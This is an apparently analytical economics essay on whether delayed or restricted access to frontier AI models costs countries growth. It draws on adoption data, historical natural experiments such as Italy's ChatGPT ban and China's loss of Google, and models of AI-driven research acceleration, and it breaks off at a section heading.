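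The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building with cranes overhead where the shafts had been. A broken belt no longer stopped a whole department. But owners had to build new factories to get these benefits, and many waited until the old ones wore out. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run them. A country that received every new motor nine months late would have lost almost nothing in 1905, because its factories were not yet ready to use the motors already available.

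Companies that use AI heavily are also having to reorganise. Anthropic's employees have better access to frontier models than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents they worked with interactively did six hours of work for each hour of human work. Employees produced more code and closed more sales per person, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees began building tools to monitor the agents, and managers now look more for judgement and autonomy when they hire. Anthropic made these changes far faster than factory owners did, but it is a young software company that sells the technology and has no old buildings to replace.

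### Jeffrey Ding's argument

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that with general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries at once, the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. Many other accounts of national power hold that a country rises by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits. In Ding's account, spreading a technology takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses.

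Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many skilled mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, though it did not have the best scientists. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across its industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues this was because the United States trained more software engineers and brought computers into far more of its economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country without frontier developers could do better than one that has them.

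The main objection is that the countries Ding studied could all get the technology. British, German and American firms could all buy motors and machine tools, and Japanese firms could buy computers. Unlike the inventor of an exported machine, the developer of an AI model that runs in its own data centre can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Spreading the technology then depends on the developer's permission, and a country with excellent engineers might have no good model to spread. The objection is strong if the United States holds the only good models, but much weaker while open-weight models are months behind, because engineers can work with those. Ding also has only three cases, and in the computer case the United States was both the leading inventor and the country that spread the technology best, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

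### How much countries use AI when they may all use it

The United States makes most of the leading models but ranked only 21st in the world in the second quarter of 2026 by the share of its working-age population using AI. Its share was 33.0%, compared with 64.3% in Singapore, over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 18.8% worldwide. These are Microsoft's estimates, reported in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item.

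Microsoft (2026) also compares AI use in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with use in the Global South. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the North and 13.1% in the South used AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%. News reports described a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. In relative terms, though, it barely changed, since the South's rate was 57% of the North's at the start and 56% at the end. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early-2025 rate in late 2028, about three and a half years after the North did.

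Microsoft can't observe most of this use directly. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, the company mainly sees which Windows desktops and tablets visit one of 19 AI tools, and scales the numbers up for phones and other devices. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa and South Asia. Microsoft also counts someone who asked one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the data only partly capture Apple devices and lack consolidated figures for Russia, Iran and China. American developers exclude these countries, among others, so Microsoft's figures can't show how exclusion affects use.

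Anthropic counts conversations with its own model, which is a better measure of how much people use AI but covers only one product. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A country scores 1 if its use is proportional to its working-age population. In August 2025, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and South Korea 3.7, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*).

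Much of this difference is associated with income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.7% higher use, so a country that is twice as rich uses Claude about 62% more per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, analyzed the same data separately for poor, middle-income and rich countries. Doubling income was associated with 69% more use among poor countries but only 36% more among middle-income ones such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries use more AI than their wealth predicts. The smaller increase alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that income matters less for differences within the group. But Strauss is right that these data, which exclude China, can't show how AI use affects living standards, because Anthropic did not measure its effect on productivity.

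The gaps in use between countries have not begun to close. Anthropic (2026) found them unchanged between August and November 2025. Its next report, Anthropic (2026), found that the 20 highest-use countries' share of all use per person had risen from 45% to 48% by February. These six months are too short a period to show a trend.

American states make a cleaner comparison than countries because they share a legal system, language and prices, and get every model on the same day. Yet Washington, D.C., and Utah used Claude almost four times as much as expected from their populations. Anthropic estimated how quickly these differences were shrinking from the change between August and November 2025. At that rate, a state using Claude twice as much as expected would fall to 1.7 times after three months and 1.1 times after two years, and all states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to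 five years. Three months later, the company revised this to five to nine years. Even two to five years is several times longer than open models lag behind frontier models in capability, and these estimates cover only differences within one rich country with full access.

OpenAI compared subscribers to the same $20 plan, ChatGPT Plus, in more than 70 countries. It counted the tokens that the model uses for reasoning before it answers, which rise with the difficulty of the request. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many as those in the lagging ones, and the highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poor countries may be unusually keen users, since $20 is a large part of a monthly income there. The figures therefore show that some people in poor countries use advanced features intensively once they can pay for them,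 but not that Pakistan as a whole uses AI more deeply than Germany. Meanwhile, among active users of the business version of ChatGPT, which companies pay for, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used the reasoning models.

Surveys of firms aren't limited to one AI platform, but they usually record only whether a firm uses AI. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026), about 23% of formal firms in India use AI in some way. The American figure is 43%, and India trails by even more in advanced uses. In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as firms overall, as Gibson (2026) reports from the organisation's latest outlook in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*. A small firm in France can buy the same models as a large one, but it is less likely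 to have someone whose job is to work out how to use them.

### What AI needs around it

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Factories needed new buildings and trained engineers before electric motors made them more productive. AI needs at least electricity, an internet connection, skilled users, competent managers and digital records. The World Bank judges that putting AI to work is now a bigger problem for countries than the technology itself. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline. In South Asia, unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy hold firms back.

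Digital records matter because a model can warn a clinic about a dangerous combination of drugs only if the clinic records its prescriptions in a form the model can read. Appel and colleagues found this problem even among businesses that had already built Claude into their software. A model needs the right background information for complex work, and some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise before they could supply it. Management also matters, because a manager who does not know which step of a job causes delays won't know where AI would help.

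Users also seem to get better with practice. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, models and countries, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Part of this gap could exist because people who got little out of Claude stopped using it. If practice is the cause, people can get much of it on an older or open model, so those in a country without the newest one can build their skills while they wait.

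In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the development economist Daniel Björkegren argues that the value of better models depends on their complements. He separates information from intelligence. Basic chatbots make information easy to get, which helps a farmer or a teacher in a place the web hardly reached. Frontier models also plan, use tools and carry out long tasks. Björkegren expects an economy to gain less from each additional bit of planning, analysis and design where the complements are scarce. If millions of data scientists went to work for smallholder farms, the farms would probably not produce much more, because other things limit them.

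The number of knowledge workers also matters. Managers, technicians and professionals make up 41% of workers in high-income countries and fewer than 10% in low- and middle-income ones. Firms in rich countries currently use AI to assist people they already employ, so a country with few knowledge workers has little work of this kind for AI to assist. Björkegren acknowledges some evidence against his view. A college education raises wages slightly more in poorer countries than in rich ones, which suggests that skilled thinking is valuable there. But some of those graduates work abroad or in call centres that serve foreign customers, so their wages may not show how much the local economy would gain from more intelligence.

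If this argument is right, a poor country loses less than a rich one from having to use last year's model, and it would also gain less from getting the best one.

### What equal access does and does not prove

If use differs this much between places that may buy the same models, something other than legal access must be limiting most of them today. Under the assumptions of Merali's formula, getting every model a year late reduces a country's gain from AI by 18%, and a nine-month delay reduces it by 14%. Using AI for 18% less of the work would reduce the gain as much as the one-year delay. The share of Indian firms that use AI is 47% below the American share. If the share of firms using AI were a fair guide to the share of work done with it, India would lose more than twice as much from low use as from a one-year delay.

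Restricting access also does little damage where few people use AI, and more as use spreads. If Indian firms used AI for 23% of the work it can help with, a one-year delay in access would reduce GDP by about 0.4%, compared with about 1.5% if they used it for all of that work. Both estimates are too high for India because the formula uses American figures for the share of work that AI can do, but the ratio between them holds.

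This inference has limits, because countries with the same legal access can differ in what people can afford. A $20 subscription is cheap in Israel and expensive in Nigeria, so some of the link between income and use reflects price, which restricts access as effectively as a law does. Cheaper models would help, and prices are falling fast, but this part of the gap comes from limited access, not slow adoption.

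A country's average AI use also doesn't show which users need access most. A chip designer or a drug company may already use the strongest model every day, and a nine-month delay in access would hurt it immediately, even if the rest of the country uses little AI. Such firms are few, but they may account for a large part of a rich country's exports or research.

High use also doesn't prove high productivity. Seven in ten working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, but that figure doesn't distinguish between people who use it to run a business and people who use it to plan a holiday. So the data support the claim that access is not what limits use in most countries, but they are weaker evidence that more use would make those countries richer.

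### When access could become the limit

The supply of electric motors mattered more once factories were ready to use them. Access to AI models may also matter more as firms reorganise, train their staff and digitise their records. Countries with high use would reach this point first. Singapore, Israel and South Korea have less to gain than India from further adoption of the models they already have, and more to lose if access to the next ones is restricted.

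AI systems are also beginning to need less guidance from their users. Anthropic (2026) found that producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, its agent. If a model no longer needs a skilled person to guide it, a shortage of skilled people no longer holds back its use, and the quality of the model matters more. However, much of this change comes from the software around the model. When Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, those in Claude Code still left considerably more decisions to the AI. A restricted country could build a similar agent around an open-weight model.

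Better models can also speed up adoption. The Star reports that Microsoft's researchers think weak performance in languages other than English has slowed the spread of AI, and that progress in Asian languages is helping some countries catch up. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter of 2026. If a country whose language only the newest models handle well had no access to those models, it would fall a few months behind in capability, and fewer of its people would start using AI at all. An open model that local developers train on their own language could fill that gap, and the World Bank recommends this kind of adaptation to most developing countries.

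The strongest reason to expect access to matter more than adoption is work that firms hand over to AI completely. Claude Fable 5 completed 62% fewer of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index than the model that succeeded it five months later. That difference is larger than the gap in AI use between Indian and American firms. If this kind of delegation became a large part of the economy, being months behind in AI capability could reduce a country's productivity more than moderately lower adoption would.

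Björkegren thinks full automation could even reverse the disadvantage of poor countries. A shopkeeper who has never had a marketing department could ask AI for a whole campaign, while an office worker in a rich country might use it to reformat a spreadsheet. Countries with few professionals may also have fewer laws and interest groups that protect professional work from automation. But experts would still have to judge the results, and Björkegren suspects that among poorer countries only the better-off ones, such as Brazil and India, have enough of them. The IMF adds that power supplies, data centres and jobs that need a physical presence can limit economy-wide gains even when frontier models improve quickly.

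## What happened to those who lost access to foreign technology?

To learn what happens when people come to rely on a foreign technology and then lose it, economists look for natural experiments, events that took a technology from one group but not from a similar group. Figures on who uses AI today cannot show this. Economists compare how much each group's results changed. If output fell by 5% among those who lost access and by 2% among those who kept it, the loss of access accounts for the 3-point difference. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

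### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority banned it over privacy concerns, and OpenAI stopped serving users there. Service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's objections. Several economists have studied the episode using GitHub, which records the time of developers' activity in public projects.

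Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 professional developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. They measured this output by software releases, which are rare. On a normal day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. The ban roughly halved that share but did not significantly change these developers' total activity or the amount of code they submitted. Developers who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. Italians also searched more for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost time getting around the ban.

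Their larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first and did not confirm the fall. It covers more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before and after the ban. On an average day about 23% of them did some productive work on public projects, and the ban did not detectably change that. Among the less experienced half, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the share rose by 1.9 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced developers closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that make up much of their routine work, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because the early version often wrote faulty code and they could not spot the faults. They add that it may simply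 have distracted people.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found nearly the reverse. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, counting new projects, saved changes to code and changes submitted for review. Italian developers' output was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among novices, defined as the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, output dropped by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

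Bonabi and colleagues also looked at two activities that might affect later productivity. Developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this estimate is only weakly significant. They reviewed and discussed one another's work as much during the ban as before it, and 9.6% more once ChatGPT returned.

The length of the studies explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The first week of the ban in the 2025 data contains all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, and output was already down by 7.9% that week. It was down by 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in the next three weeks, but only the first week's fall was significant at the 5% level. The choice of measure probably matters more. A developer who saved three changes in a day instead of five counts as equally active in the main 2024 measure but as less productive in the 2025 one. This is only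 a partial explanation, however, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions. Their "less experienced" group was also much wider and included people with six years on the platform, who may use a chatbot quite differently from someone who joined last year.

Researchers disagree about which alternatives to ChatGPT Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had opened in Europe yet. GitHub's autocomplete tool, Copilot, was certainly available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in the others. The difference suggests that some developers switched to Copilot, but it is well within the margin of error, and Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few did.

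All of these estimates are averages that include people who had never used ChatGPT. If one Italian developer in five relied on it, a 6.4% fall in the average would mean a 32% fall for those who did, but nobody knows the true proportion. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that, across many studies, AI raised productivity by 20–60% in laboratory trials and 15–30% in workplace trials, but generally by less in natural experiments. Including non-users in the average may be one reason for the smaller effects. The ban was also easy to evade and too short for any firm to reorganise around it. It shows that a new and error-prone chatbot already mattered to some beginners, but not what Italy would have lost if firms had spent years building their work around a much better model.

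### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The cut-off of June 2026 is more relevant to this question, because it took away the newest model and left the previous one on sale. Every country lost Fable 5 at once, which left no unaffected countries for comparison, so Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared developers instead. The study compared 297 people who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout and never Fable 5. Hua could tell which model people were using because Claude Code can add the model's name to the work it helps to produce.

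When Fable 5 was suspended, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, and their results hardly changed. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of its users' labelled pull requests (changes submitted to a project) while it was on sale, and in fewer than 1% during the suspension. The share of pull requests accepted into the project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers did not slow down either, each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned.

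However, a better model could not raise this measure much, because project owners were already accepting 93% of these developers' pull requests within a week before Fable 5 existed. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the accepted changes had been accepted by the person who wrote them. Acceptance therefore mostly shows that a developer thought the work was finished, not how long it took, how hard it was or whether anyone else used it. The labelled pull requests are also only about 1% of those that Claude Code helps to produce.

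In a second test, Hua compared developers who switched to a newer Claude model when it came out with developers who did not. Over six such upgrades, those who switched completed 2.4% more pull requests a week, with a margin of error from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is consistent with Merali's finding that tasks take about 8% less time with each year of model progress. Anthropic released its Opus models roughly two months apart, and at Merali's rate two months of progress would save 1.4% of a developer's time, far too little for this test to detect.

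Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly hand over work that the older model can already do. That would reconcile the result with the Remote Labor Index, on which Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, because few people had built their work around the extra ability in three days. After access returned, Fable 5's former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests. Price and usage limits may have contributed, but so large a drop suggests that most of these developers did not need it for most of their work.

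Opus 4.8 was only twelve days older than Fable 5. A country that had to use a model nine months older would notice a bigger difference, so Hua's result is good evidence about briefly losing the newest model but weak evidence about a long restriction.

### China without Google

The best-studied case of a lasting loss is Google's disappearance from China. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, and by the end of June that year its search engine had become very hard to reach from the mainland. On 1 June 2014, users in China lost all of its remaining services. Chinese researchers lost the best tool for finding knowledge, but they could still use the domestic search engine Baidu and the scientific websites and databases that Google had helped people to find. In a survey of almost 800 Chinese researchers just before Google's withdrawal, more than 80% used Google to look for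 academic papers.

Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared Chinese inventors who had filed patents in the United States with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who had similar patents. After the 2014 block, the Chinese inventors drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000. Inventors with many collaborators narrowed their search less, presumably because they could ask a colleague. The effect was stronger in fields close to basic science.

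*Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) found a larger loss among economists. It compared 1,141 economists at mainland Chinese universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, before and after 2010. Adjusted for the number of co-authors, the mainland economists' publications fell by 28% and their citations by 30%.

| Group of mainland economists | Fall in publications | Fall in citations |
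|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 30% |
| With foreign co-authors | 20% | 22% |
| Top quarter by earlier impact | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Bottom quarter by earlier impact | 20% | Not significant |

The results in the table suggest that a talented elite may not cope well with losing access. The most cited economists lost the most, and staff at China's elite universities did no better than the rest, even though their universities might have been expected to get official permission to use VPNs. Baidu was a poor replacement because it ranked Chinese-language results above foreign ones.

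There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Publications dropped in the first year, although journals usually take many months to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini reply that papers in the last rounds of review require a lot of searching, because referees then ask about wider implications. They found no effect among economists who published in the top journals, but this group is very small. Chinese universities were also changing quickly in those years for other reasons, and comparing them with universities in Hong Kong and Taiwan may not fully account for those changes.

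The damage appears to have lasted longer for companies than for researchers. Hussinger and Palladini found a strong immediate effect on researchers that then appears to fade, though they had feared that researchers would fall persistently behind. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found a large and persistent fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The fall was worse in industries where foreign technology dominated and for firms with few other foreign sources. Both studies concern losses relative to what the researchers and firms would have achieved with Google. China's total research and income kept growing fast throughout, so the block slowed part of the country's catch-up without stopping it.

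### Scientists without foreign journals

Losing a search engine makes new research harder to find, but during the First World War, scientists on each side lost access to much of the other side's new research itself. The break outlasted the war because Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. In *Threats to scientific progress* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger date the interruption from 1914 to 1926.

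World War I delayed foreign journals, but it also disrupted science in other ways. To account for this, Iaria and colleagues' *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, researchers cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar. Scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive than those who had not. They produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

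The most important result for AI is that productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Highly productive scientists also lost the most in absolute terms, as did the most cited Chinese economists. This is the best historical support for the view that the next-best thing is a poor replacement for the frontier.

Two differences weaken the parallel with AI. A scientific discovery has no close substitute, whereas an older AI model can still do most of what a newer one does. A country that loses the newest model also keeps its access to the world's journals, which an older model can search and summarise. The loss would be more like that of 1914 if the best models began to make important discoveries and their owners kept the results to themselves.

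The scientific cases also seem to conflict with the Italian one, in which novices lost most. Early ChatGPT mainly told users what experienced programmers already knew, so beginners had the most to gain from it. New research, by contrast, is useful mainly to people who already know nearly everything else in their field. If AI models become tools for discovery, a restriction would mainly hurt experts rather than beginners.

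### Machines without training

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union helped China build large industrial plants known as the 156 Projects. It supplied modern machinery and, at some plants, also trained engineers, supervisors and technicians. Then the alliance between the two countries broke down unexpectedly. By that point, some plants had received both machinery and training, and some had received only machinery. China had to finish others alone with its own technology. These differences arose from delays that had little to do with the quality of a project.

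Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used these accidents of timing to follow steel plants for more than four decades. In a working-paper version, they found that plants with both machines and training did much better for a long time, while the advantage from machines alone was short-lived. The finding on training is firmer, because in an early draft they had reported that Soviet technology itself had large and lasting effects, which training then increased.

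Giorcelli found the same pattern in Italy, in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). After the Second World War, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and helped other Italian firms get advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded many firms that had qualified, and these served as the comparison group. Firms whose managers had made the trip survived longer, sold more and were more productive for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines also improved, but the gain soon faded.

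The likely reason is that machines wear out and become obsolete, whereas people who understand a machine can repair it, adapt it and choose its replacement. A steel plant kept its Soviet furnaces after the Soviet experts had gone, but a customer using an AI model on a foreign server loses it when the supplier switches it off. The customer still has the software already written with the model, the reorganised work and the staff's experience of what to delegate and how to check the results, most of which carries over to another model.

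A country that loses access to frontier models after using them for some years keeps what it has learned, which is the part that lasted longest in China and Italy. A country that loses access earlier has learned less, although it can practise on open-weight models. The Soviet withdrawal is a closer parallel for countries whose engineers work directly with a frontier developer, because ending such a partnership would also end their training.

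### When isolation built an industry

Losing foreign technology can also help domestic producers of alternatives. Juhász studied the best-known example in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018). Britain was far ahead of France in spinning cotton by machine when Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent in 1806. Smugglers kept bringing them in by different routes, but the cost of bringing in British yarn rose much more in the north of the French Empire than in the south. Because war and geography caused this difference, Juhász could treat it as accidental and compare the two regions.

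Northern French regions, which were better protected from British competition for a few years during the Napoleonic Wars, built much more mechanised spinning capacity. They still had more of it decades after the wars, and their industry produced more per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. The comparison is between French regions, so it does not show whether France as a whole gained, and French weavers had to pay more for yarn. France also kept out many British cotton goods after the wars, so its spinners never faced full British competition.

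This success depended on the blockade keeping out British yarn, which competed with French yarn, and on French manufacturers already knowing how to build a spinning machine. For AI, the French spinners correspond to a country's own model developers, who would gain customers if American models disappeared from the market. The weavers correspond to firms that only use AI. In China, too, Google's exit removed the only large rival of Baidu, which already had 58% of the search market, but it made the work of inventors and economists worse.

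Modern sanctions usually cut off access to knowledge as well. *Technological Decoupling* (2024), a study of US export and licensing restrictions on Chinese firms, found that targeted firms produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The harm was smaller for firms that already held many patents and for those in fields where China was close to the American level. US firms with Chinese partners also produced fewer patents. But the study measures the firms under sanctions, while any boost to domestic industry would appear mainly among their Chinese suppliers and competitors. It shows that isolation hurts firms that depended on foreigners, but does not rule out that others gained.

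Chinese AI developers have had some of the protection from foreign competition that French spinners had, since Beijing blocks ChatGPT and the main American companies refuse Chinese customers. They now trail the frontier by months. It is impossible to say how much of that success they owe to isolation, because we can't observe how they would have done without it. They have also drawn on American research and, to an unknown extent, on the outputs of American models, so they were never completely isolated. Most other countries would find it harder to match China's progress behind similar barriers. A protected market gives a local developer customers, but the developer would still need chips and engineers, and a small country would have few customers to share the cost.

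### How closely each case resembles losing an AI model

| Case | How long it lasted | Nearest substitute | What people lost | Resemblance to an AI restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN | A new tool | Similar service, but too early and too short |
| Fable 5 | 19 days | Opus 4.8, almost as good | Only the newest version | Similar loss, but too short and with too close a substitute |
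| Google in China | Since 2010 | Baidu, weak on foreign material | The best search tool | Closest overall |
| Foreign science | 12 years | Research from home | New knowledge | Close only if AI makes discoveries that stay secret |
| Soviet aid to China | Permanent | Chinese technology | Training and further machines | Close for joint projects with a developer |
| British yarn in France | About 7 years | French yarn | A competing product | Close for a country's AI developers, not its AI users |

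China's loss of Google is the closest parallel to a long AI restriction. A foreign company ran the service on its own servers, users lost it for political reasons, and a weaker domestic product remained. But people use AI models for far more than search, so an AI restriction would affect many workers who never needed Google for their jobs. Open-weight models could soften the loss, since they are available to everyone and keep improving, and a firm can run several side by side.

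The patent result gives a rough idea of what such a loss could do to a whole economy. Suppose a country's own innovations add 1% a year to its productivity, the leader grows at 2%, and the country closes 3% of its gap with the leader each year, which is about the rate that Aghion and colleagues' estimates imply. In the Nelson–Phelps catch-up model, the country's productivity settles at 75% of the leader's. If its innovations lost 8% of their value, as Chinese inventions did, and the loss were permanent, they would add 0.92% a year and its productivity would settle at 73.5% of the leader's. The country would end up about 2% poorer than with full access, and that difference would then stop growing.

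The loss would be greater if the restriction also slowed the country's copying of foreign techniques. If the rate at which it closes the gap also fell from 3% to 2% a year, it would settle at about 65% of the leader's level, 13% poorer than with full access. Chinese firms under US sanctions lost ground mostly because they worked less with American inventors, and Chinese researchers with foreign colleagues were hurt less by losing Google than those without. A country that loses a model but keeps its partners, journals and trained people is therefore likely to stay near the milder of these two results.

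## Can a lead in AI feed on itself?

The calculations so far mostly took the leader's growth rate as given, so they leave out the most serious version of the claim, that a lead in AI could feed on itself. If frontier models can do AI research, the country with the best models can use them to build better ones, then use those to go faster still. Leicht described such a cycle for materials and product design, where factories and customers slow it down. Research on AI software needs no factory, so the cycle could run much faster there. Economists have an equation to work out whether it would speed up or die down.

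### The equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the idea production function in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is at most 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers find only 41% more ideas. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones.

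With a fixed number of researchers, ideas grow at a steady percentage rate only if φ equals 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Steady progress in those industries has therefore required more and more researchers.

AI changes this because it can supply the effort itself. Let "ideas" stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI models can do on a given number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort then equals computing power times existing ideas, and the equation becomes

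new ideas per year = δ × (computing power)^λ × (existing ideas)^(λ + φ)

If λ + φ is exactly 1, ideas grow at a constant percentage rate, even with no new chips. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of ideas multiplies the yearly flow of new ones by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If the sum is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% with each doubling.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the same condition and adds that it describes only an explosion of cheap AI labour. The equation ignores that AI systems doing research could also make their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

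### Two countries, a year apart

Suppose two countries are identical, except that AI takes over research in one a year earlier than in the other. In each country, ideas grow by 50% a year at first, and neither learns from the other. The table shows the follower's AI efficiency as a share of the leader's.

| Years after the leader starts | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 59% |
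| 2 | 69% | 61% | 55% |
| 5 | 79% | 61% | 40% |
| 8 | 84% | 61% | 13% |
| 9 | 85% | 61% | 3% |

Below the threshold, the follower catches up without copying anything, because the leader hits diminishing returns first. At the threshold, the gap stays constant. Above it, the two diverge, because the same one-year delay leaves the follower further behind each year.

When λ + φ is 1.2, the formula gives the leader infinite efficiency in year ten. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would stop the process first. If both countries faced the same limit, the follower would reach it a year later and the gap would close. An acceleration therefore creates a very large gap, but whether it lasts depends on how far away the limit is and what the leader does in the meantime.

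Ord also points to the generation time, the time one AI system needs to produce the next. Capabilities cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training runs now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If three months were a hard minimum, a follower one year behind would always be four generations behind. The gap in capabilities would still widen if each generation improved by a larger percentage than the one before.

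### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for each workday of human labour. In May, the agents were still working fewer hours than the people. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

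OpenAI reported in November that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

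Those success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. The rate goes up if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, even if the agents are no better, and goes down if researchers become more ambitious. Planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did in August, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and computing power may run short.

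Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that the models have some judgement as well as speed, although the company was evaluating its own product.

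### Are the returns high enough?

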